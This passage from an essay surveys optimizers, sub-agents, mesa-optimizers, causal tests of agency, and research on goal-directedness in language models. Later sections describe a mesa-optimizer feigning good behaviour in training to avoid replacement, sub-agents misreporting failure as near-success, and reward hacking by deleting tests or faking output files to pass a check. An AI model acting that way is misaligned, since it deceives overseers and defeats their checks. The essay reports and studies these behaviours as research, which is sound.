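Isolation can also improve the answers. Yang, Li and colleagues, in *How Recursive Language Models Generalize*, compared recursive models with models that write all their reasoning in one sequence. The single-sequence models caught up on problems like those in training but did much worse on longer or more deeply nested ones. Some had learned shortcuts, such as copying an earlier number that happened to equal the answer throughout the training data. A recursive model can't learn that shortcut because the number isn't in its context.

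This advantage holds only if the correct answer to a subproblem depends entirely on the subproblem's description. If a fact outside the description matters, isolation hides it just as it hides a misleading number.

### Proofs in pieces

Computer-checked mathematics meets this condition unusually well. In 2012, a team led by Georges Gonthier finished a computer-checked proof of the odd order theorem after six years of work. The theorem is an important step towards the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetries.

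Mathematicians divide a long proof into lemmas, which are smaller statements they prove on the way to the main theorem. In a proof-checking language such as Lean, someone can state the lemmas without proofs and have the computer confirm that they would imply the theorem. Different people or AI agents can then prove different lemmas. To prove a lemma, they need its statement, the definitions and any earlier results the proof will use. The checker accepts or rejects the proof regardless of what the lemma is for. Lemmas are also serializable in Korf's sense, because proving one never makes another unproved.

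Someone still has to choose the lemmas when the work is divided this way. A lemma can be true but useless, or false and therefore unprovable. Fixing a false lemma can mean changing a statement that other lemmas rely on, and someone then has to look beyond the one lemma. The checker also can't detect when a formal statement doesn't mean what the mathematicians intended.

### What a sub-agent optimizes for

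Dividing a proof this way among a team of AI agents does not guarantee that each agent is a narrow optimizer. The checker's criterion is narrow, but an agent may have a different one. One agent might rank its draft proofs by whether they are valid, while another might rank them by how the agent in charge of the project will respond, such as by giving it more computing time. The two may hand in the same text if both find a valid proof, but if neither does, the first reports that it failed, while the second might report that it is nearly finished.

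Starting a copy with an empty context limits what the copy reads, but it doesn't remove what the model learned in training or determine what the copy's criterion is about. Suppose the agent trying to improve the school sends a copy of itself the two draft timetables and asks which has fewer clashes. The copy could count the clashes and answer A. From the same message, it could also work out that the question probably comes from an agent like itself, predict that the head will reject any timetable that moves Friday sport, and answer B.

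The matching routine that assigned rooms in the earlier example could not represent the head or the agent that called it. A language model can represent both, but whether it does so when asked to count clashes depends on its training and can't be determined from the length of the message alone.

### The stairs and the house

If a sub-agent is truly narrow, the main risk is that it will answer its question too literally. The sub-agent that designs the stairs in Demski and Garrabrant's house-building example therefore needs a goal that can "point back" to the main goal without including all of it.

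Suppose the upper floor of a house is 2.7 metres above the lower one, and the plan leaves three metres of floor for a straight staircase. Fifteen steps up of 18 centimetres each need 14 treads, so each tread can be only about 21 centimetres deep, which makes the staircase rather steep. Moving one wall by half a metre would allow treads of 25 centimetres. A designer whose criterion covers only staircases that fit the plan will never suggest moving the wall, however well it searches. But if the criterion were only comfort, with no requirement to fit the plan, the designer might run the staircase through the kitchen.

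The stair designer could partly solve this by returning a short list instead of a single answer, with the best staircase that fits in three metres and the best that fits in three and a half. The agent can then decide whether the extra half-metre is worth moving the wall. The designer never has to consider the kitchen, so its criterion stays narrow. This works only if someone has foreseen that the length of the stairs might be negotiable. The list also grows quickly, since ten such quantities with two values each would give 1,024 staircases to design.

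Demski and Garrabrant also ask how an agent could tell a part to "do X" without in effect telling it to convince the rest of the agent that it is doing X. If the stair designer's score comes from an inspection, a design that hides its weak joints from the inspector scores as well as one without weak joints. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being reliable when someone optimizes for it. Lemmas are such good subproblems partly because a proof checker is hard to fool, but most parts of a house have no equally good checker.

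They think these difficulties may be manageable where people design every part or an AI system deliberately sets each subgoal. The difficulties are harder to manage when nobody knows how to divide the problem any further and the agent has to search by trial and error.

### Searching for a solver

Someone who doesn't know how to write a good translation program can search for one by training a large network on examples until it translates well. Demski and Garrabrant extend this to richer problems and more powerful searches, where the best result may itself be an optimizer. They call an optimizer that another optimization process produced a *mesa-optimizer*, whether or not anyone intended it, and they call the process that produced it the *base optimizer*.

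A mesa-optimizer is likely to have a somewhat different goal from the base optimizer. The base optimizer keeps whatever scores well on the cases it checks, and a solver that repeated the base optimizer's search would save nothing. A useful solver therefore has to simplify the problem, usually by aiming for something easier to find that correlates with a high score. In one example, a search for a good way to make pizza may find an optimizer that enjoys kneading dough.

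Suppose a company trains a network to write school timetables, and in all of its training cases the timetables with the fewest clashes also have the fewest free periods for teachers. The network might learn to search for timetables with few free periods, and it would still pass every test. At a school where most teachers work part time, the two goals would conflict, and the network would keep removing free periods even as clashes increased. This could happen even if the company had specified exactly the right criterion.

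This mesa-optimizer is narrow because it ranks timetables by something written in them. Demski and Garrabrant worry more about powerful mesa-optimizers, which they expect to have an incentive to become agentic. If one had a goal about the world and understood that it was in training, it could perform well to avoid being replaced, then pursue its own goal after the tests ended. But the incentive depends on the goal, because a network whose goal is few free periods on the page gains nothing by deceiving anyone. It isn't clear how often a search for timetables would produce a network with a different goal.

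Testing alone can't rule it out. Demski and Garrabrant imagine looking for a program that only ever prints 1, when we can run programs but can't understand their code. Some programs of a given length print 1 for a very long time and then print 0. As program length increases, the longest such delay grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. So we can't plan a test in advance that is long enough for us to trust every program that passes it.

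### Anything might be relevant

All these methods leave something out of the subproblem, and the philosopher Jerry Fodor doubted that anyone can know in advance what is safe to leave out. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that perception depends on *modules*, specialized systems that can use only a restricted range of information. For example, two lines of equal length look unequal when one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has arrowheads pointing inwards. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because the visual system can't use that knowledge.

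According to Fodor, deciding what to believe is different because any fact may be relevant to any question. A teacher planning a timetable in August might learn more from a newspaper report about a bus strike than from the list of rooms. Some considerations also depend on everything a person believes. For instance, whether a new explanation makes matters simpler depends on what else it has to fit, so a module with access only to its own small input can't assess this.

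In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), Fodor added an objection about how problems reach the modules. If one module deals with faces and another with cheating, something has to recognize which problems are about cheating. It must look at a wider range of information than the cheating module does, so it is less specialized. A mind therefore can't be specialized at every level, which is almost the reverse of the regress argument.

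Defenders of modular minds have proposed several ways that modules could divide up work without a central system to assign it. H. Clark Barrett compares modules to enzymes in *Enzymatic Computation and Cognitive Modularity* (2005). An enzyme meets many kinds of molecule in a cell but acts only on those that fit it, so nothing has to sort the molecules first. Modules could similarly share a common pool of information, with each processing only the kind that fits it. Dan Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* suggests that modules compete for the brain's limited resources. Which modules run then depends on the whole situation, although no module has information about all of it.

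Peter Carruthers, in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), distinguishes information that a system can never use from information that it doesn't use on a given occasion. A search that checks only a few promising items each time may still be able to reach any belief eventually. Steven Pinker objects in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that Fodor has set the standard too high. Science does find connections between distant subjects, but it takes many people many years, and individuals often miss relevant facts.

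Carruthers and Pinker explain convincingly how people manage without checking everything, but their answers allow for people sometimes leaving out something important. A search that stops early may miss the bus strike. Although the count of clashes is the same whether or not the buses run, the omission affects the earlier decision that the timetabling program needed only the enrolment table and the room list. Whoever made that decision can't have checked everything else, because splitting the problem was supposed to avoid that work.

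Checking a lemma's proof has no such problem, although the idea for the lemma may come from a completely different part of mathematics.

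## How to tell which kind of optimizer a system is

When an agent asks a copy of itself which of two timetables has fewer clashes, the answer may not show whether the copy counted the clashes or predicted what the head of the school would accept. To find out, someone can change how the head reacts, let the copy learn of it, and see whether its answer changes.

### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a definition: an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent in this sense, because it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to fit a pipe stops the water very well, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. Flint's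 definition depends instead on whether a system still reaches its target after a disturbance.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intended with probability $p = 0.75$ and slips the other way the rest of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

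$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70.$$

If the mouse goes left, the probability is 0.30. Moving the cheese swaps the two numbers, and so does making the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the wrong side.

| Chance of moving as intended | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it goes right | Success if it goes left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
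| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that is after the cheese will go left if either thing changes, but right if both change.

Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as where the mouse ends up on one trial, from *mechanism variables*, which determine how the ordinary variables depend on one another. Here $p$ is the mechanism for the mouse's position, $q$ is the mechanism for whether that position has the cheese, and the mouse's decision rule is the mechanism for its choice. Experimenters change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether the decision rule changes. They have to give the mouse enough trials to notice, because if they moved the cheese for a single trial without its knowledge, it would still go right, whether or not it was an agent.

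The experimenters can also test what the mouse wants for its own sake by handing out cheese at random, regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

Psychologists use similar experiments to distinguish goal-directed actions from habits. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes experiments in which an animal first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenters then either give it the food whether or not it presses (*contingency degradation*) or let it eat that food until it is full (*outcome devaluation*). An animal that presses the lever to get the food will press less, while one that presses out of habit will keep pressing.

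These tests can go wrong in both directions. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) found that contingency degradation can miss habits in people (*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*). Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) found that goal-directed actions look like habits if experimenters don't devalue the outcome properly (*The evaluation of devaluation*). A machine could also fail the causal test because it never learned of the change.

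### Frozen policies and the processes that make them

Suppose someone replaces a heater with an air conditioner. The thermostat will still switch the air conditioner on when the room is cold, so the thermostat fails the test. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the air conditioner, so the thermostat and its design process together pass.

Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems that learn by trial and reward. Suppose engineers train a network on the mouse's task until it always goes right, then freeze it. If they move the cheese, the network will keep going right and succeed only 30 percent of the time. If they train it again, it will learn to go left. Only the training process, not the frozen policy, passes the test. On this account, simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

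Co-author Tom Everitt applied this to a spinal reflex in the comments on zac_kenton's post *Discovering Agents* (2022), which summarizes the work. The reflex would be different if humans had evolved in a different world, so it inherits its agency from evolution. Everitt suggested calling systems "proper agents" if they can adapt without evolving again or being redesigned, as people can.

Evolution can pass the test, so the test is broader than the definition of an agentic optimizer. Evolution adapts organisms to the effects of what they do, but it doesn't predict those effects or rank options by them.

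### Four systems under the test

We can apply the test to the school whose head protects Friday sport, where timetable A has fewer clashes on paper but timetable B leads to fewer in use. If the head stops objecting to moving sport, A will lead to no clashes and B to one.

| Optimizer | Choice if the head protects Friday sport | Choice if the head lets it move |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow timetabling function | A | A |
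| Agentic optimizer | B | A |

The narrow function fails the test because its choice stays the same when the effects of its output change. It would return something else if the enrolments changed, but those are part of its input.

However, the same function passes if the tester treats its penalty score as part of the world. If the school doubles the penalty for back-to-back exams, the timetables' scores change, and the program may choose a different timetable. It then meets the causal definition of an agent, with a good score as its goal. Any optimizer that runs a new search each time will pass, because it responds to changes in its own criterion. To separate narrow from agentic optimizers, the tester has to change something that happens after the output leaves the program.

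A chess program gives the same pair of results. If someone edits the rules in its code so that pawns can move backwards, its search will use backward moves when they help. But if IBM had started losing money every time Deep Blue won, Deep Blue would have played the same moves.

A next-word predictor with frozen weights keeps making the same guesses whatever people do with them. Retraining it on the same old texts doesn't make it respond to how people use its guesses, since the guesses can't affect those texts. If engineers retrain it on new texts that its guesses have influenced, its guesses will change, so this training process passes the test. But the process may only be fitting the new data, like the forecaster that repeatedly corrects itself, so passing doesn't show that a system chooses outputs for their effects. The tester also has to check whether the system moves towards accurate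 predictions or towards predictions that make the future easier to predict.

Most people use these predictors only after further training has turned them into assistants. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) found that models trained on human feedback were consistently worse at predicting text than the models they came from, even on text similar to their feedback data. This suggests the extra training moved them away from prediction as a criterion.

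A language-model agent can pass with frozen weights if someone tells it about the change. For example, it might recommend B, then read that the head now allows sport to move, and recommend A. The message replaces the repeated trials used with the mouse. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) proposes a similar version of outcome devaluation, in which researchers train an agent to earn something and then tell it that what it earned is worthless. It also warns that an agent can solve simple tasks in many ways. The timetabling agent, for instance, might switch to A just because the message made moving sport sound normal.

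A good test would therefore include messages that mention sport but leave the head's rule unchanged. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) includes tests of this kind in a benchmark that measures whether an agent's action follows the fact that should decide it and stays the same when only irrelevant details change. The benchmark measures control of actions, and the paper does not claim that a high score shows agency.

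### What the tester has to choose

When the language-model agent switches to A, one could say that its policy has changed, because it now chooses timetables by a different rule. One could also say that its policy is the rule it has always used to turn messages into answers, and that it has simply received a new message. Abel, Barreto and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) that such questions have no answer until someone chooses a *reference frame*, which includes where the system ends and its surroundings begin, which causes to consider, what counts as having a goal, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting.

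Kenton and colleagues accept that their results depend on the choice of variables. They give the example of a designer who draws a blueprint for a thermometer. If the model includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision and accuracy is the goal. If the model leaves out accuracy, the goal becomes a certain kind of thermometer.

The boundary matters especially for agents built from parts. In a common design, a *critic* predicts the reward for each action and an *actor* takes the action the critic rates highest. If actions start to have different effects, the critic changes its ratings and the actor follows them. The actor's own goal is a high rating and the critic's is an accurate one, but together they form one agent whose goal is reward. Someone who models only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that nothing in the system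 is trying to influence the world.

In the comments on the post, Ryan Carey objected that researchers have to decide what counts as a policy before they can run the test, and doubted that there is an objectively right way to decide. Everitt agreed that the method needs such a division, but said that repeated trials provide a natural one. Carey's objection is a good reason not to expect an automatic agent detector, but it matters less when the question is specific. Once a tester asks whether a program's timetable depends on the head's rule, the answer depends on the program, not the tester.

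### Whether passing requires a copy

The mouse can pass the causal test by learning about ice and cheese, without any description of how it makes decisions. The test therefore detects sensitivity to effects rather than self-reference.

Another experiment could test for self-reference. In the school where the head forecasts the draft, she gives up a classroom as a changing room if she expects sport to move. Suppose she finds another changing room, so she keeps the classroom whatever she forecasts. A then leads to no clashes and B to one.

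| How the program chooses | If the forecast can cost a classroom | If it can't |
|---|---|---|
| Counts clashes on paper | A | A |
| Traces the effects of the draft | A | A |
| Treats the forecast and the draft as one choice | B | A |

Only the last program responds, because the experiment changes a consequence of being predicted and leaves the effects of the draft alone.

Kenton and colleagues' procedure would miss this because it assumes that an agent doesn't try to influence outcomes through other agents' responses to its decision rule. In one of their examples, an agent can affect its own payoff only in that way, and the procedure misclassifies its decision as a chance event. They leave open which agents learn to use this kind of influence.

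### Learners that shift their own data

An earlier experiment had found a very simple learner that does something like this. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied whether learners would improve their scores by changing the data they received later. A news recommender, for example, can predict clicks better by learning more about its users or by driving away the unpredictable ones.

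In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that average zero. Its score depends on squared error, so its best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. Predicting above 0.5 therefore makes its current error larger and its next error smaller.

In another test, an agent plays a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma against its own previous move.

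| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round. But an agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to maximize only its current reward, so they wanted it to defect.

Ordinary learners almost always behaved as intended in both tests. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often gave up current reward for future reward, although nobody had changed the reward.

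Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward for each action, sometimes failed even without a population. The agent took the action with the higher estimate in nine-tenths of rounds and a random action in the rest. If its successive moves were unrelated, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that has been cooperating usually plays against its own earlier cooperation, which makes cooperating look better than it is. In the same way, an agent that has been defecting usually plays against its own earlier defection, which makes defecting look worse than it is. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time.

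By the time this agent chooses, its previous move is as fixed as the head's forecast. It cooperates anyway because both moves come from the same policy. If the previous move stopped affecting the reward, the same method would learn to defect, so the agent would also pass the test for self-reference, even though it contains two running averages and no description of itself. Passing even that test therefore can't prove that an optimizer's criterion contains a copy.

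Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site, where showing people an article increased their interest in similar ones, and users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, but it also changed the audience faster and shifted people's interests further. When recommenders with the same accuracy were compared, those trained this way caused more change only above 60 percent accuracy. A remedy that moved learners between copies of their environment, so that they didn't benefit from their own investments, worked well in the two small tests but poorly on the news site.

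Later work examined the incentives more closely. Oesterheld and colleagues proved results about scoring rules, and Kenton and colleagues looked at a proposal to reward recommenders for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks. If engineers build that model from records of how people responded to past recommendations, it will reflect how recommendations change opinions. The recommender will then adapt to changes in how easily people can be influenced, so it passes the causal test even though it is never rewarded for real clicks.

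### Search inside trained networks

Researchers can also look inside a network for the internal search that *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* requires of an optimizer. Jenner and colleagues did this in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) with Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program that normally combines a neural network with a separate search. They tested only the network that suggests moves, without the separate search.

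The researchers chose puzzles with one best line of play that is hard to find without thinking ahead. They then used *activation patching*, replacing part of the network's internal activity with activity from another position and measuring how its output changed. Patching the activity at squares where later moves in the solution would land had unusually large effects. The network was therefore using information about future moves.

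*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, although this varies greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on puzzles that the network gets wrong and found that learned preferences can override the look-ahead when the network chooses a move.

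These experiments are good evidence that training can put something like a search inside a network. They don't suggest that the network is agentic, since it looks ahead only to moves on the board. Finding a search shows that a system optimizes, but researchers still have to find out what the search ranks.

### How language models pursue goals

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how fully models use their abilities to achieve a goal. They define goal-directedness as

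$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_c - R_0},$$

where $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the result of acting at random, and $R_c$ is the best result it could get with the abilities it has. If random towers of blocks average 15 centimetres, a model with certain abilities could build towers of 18, and it actually builds towers of 17, its score is two thirds.

To estimate $R_c$, the researchers tested each ability separately in eight models in March and April 2025. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using a measuring tool with an error of about 10 percent. It could measure each block any number of times. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, noted that it should probably measure them again, and started building anyway. Claude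 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

This score measures effort, not what a criterion is about. A timetabling program that used all its abilities to count clashes would get a perfect score and still be narrow.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, as it navigated grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. Its performance did not change significantly when they rotated or reflected a grid, or swapped the start and the goal.

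One comparison is a small causal test. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Removing the door made the key useless, and the model then collected it in only 17 percent of runs. It had mostly adapted to the change, but 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. The model seems to have partly kept a habit of seeking the key after it stopped being useful, and Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

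They also trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70 percent of squares correctly and usually placed the model and the goal close to their real positions. On average, 58 percent of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the reconstructed map, so the model may often have been heading for the goal using an inaccurate map. Another network was trained to predict the model's next moves from its activity. Before the model had done any reasoning, this network got the next five moves right 7.3 percent of the time, compared with 0.1 percent for random guesses.

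The evidence that the model uses this map is weaker than the evidence for look-ahead in Leela. Patching changed the model's moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once. They looked for the model's position and plans, not for a description of how it makes decisions, so the experiment is evidence about its sensitivity to effects, not about self-reference.

Researchers also study goals by testing whether an agent can drop a temporary one. In *Technical Report* (2025), Arike and colleagues had agents trade shares in a simulation, sometimes pursuing an interim goal before their main one. They counted an agent as drifting if it bought the wrong shares or failed to sell those left over from the interim phase. According to *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), more recent agents are good at keeping to their goal under pressure, but if they receive a record of a weaker agent drifting, they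 often drift too.

An agent's goal can therefore come from the text it is given. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) similarly argues that when a prompt supplies an objective, a model's deceptive behaviour doesn't show that the model has that objective of its own, and that no known experiment settles whether it does. This is a serious problem for identifying a model's own goals. It matters less for classifying the optimizer, because a criterion supplied by a prompt can still be about a world that contains the agent.

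The model's written reasoning is another clue. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested whether such reasoning affects what agents do. Each of its 396 test cases combined the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another that had led to a different action. The reasoning from the other decision substantially affected which action the model preferred, but had less effect once the model strongly favoured one. A model's written reasoning is therefore some evidence about its criterion, but not a complete record of it.

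### Reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward without doing the intended task. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains why programming agents can do this. Developers build many training tasks from old bug reports and reward an agent if its code passes hidden tests. Passing the tests only approximates fixing the bug, so an agent may be able to get the reward by deleting tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, ending the program early with a success signal, or finding the original fix in its environment.

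Models vary widely in how often they use such exploits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found exploits in 13.9 percent of cases for DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none for Claude Opus 4.5, which completed 88.5 percent of its tasks. Models can behave this way without task-specific training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) gave leading models text versions of some small test environments, and they earned high visible rewards while doing poorly on hidden safety objectives. Some behaviour that looked safe came from models misunderstanding the task.

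Reward hacking by itself doesn't show that a model is agentic. A program that schedules exams to minimize clashes could return an empty timetable if no rule requires every exam to take place. That would be a perfect solution to a badly chosen problem, and the program would still be narrow. Code that passes tests by recognizing their inputs may be the same sort of solution.

Deleting a test is more suggestive of agentic optimization, because it changes the check instead of the answer. But it could also be a habit that training rewarded. Outcome devaluation could help distinguish these explanations. Researchers could tell the agent that the graders will use their own copy of the tests, so deleting the local ones achieves nothing. If the agent then stops deleting them, it was probably doing so to influence the grading.

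*Tmax* (2026) describes a case that gives more direct evidence. An agent had to extract figures from financial documents but accidentally deleted the originals. It created placeholder files with the same names and wrote the results by hand. It reasoned that "the task evaluation likely checks the final state". The attempt scored zero, but the agent had predicted how the check would work and acted on that prediction. At least for that decision, its criterion seems to have included the outcome of the check as well as the accuracy of the figures.

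To fake the files, the agent needed a model of the check but not of itself. Researchers could test for a self-model by basing part of the score on a prediction of the agent's behavior. Suppose faking the files would earn 100 marks and honest work 70. The graders ran a copy of the agent on the same task yesterday, and they will deduct 50 marks today if the copy cheated, whatever the agent does. An agent that considers only the effects of its actions will still cheat, because cheating earns 30 more marks whether or not the deduction applies. An agent that expects its copy to have made the same choice will compare 50 marks for cheating with 70 for honest work, and do the work.
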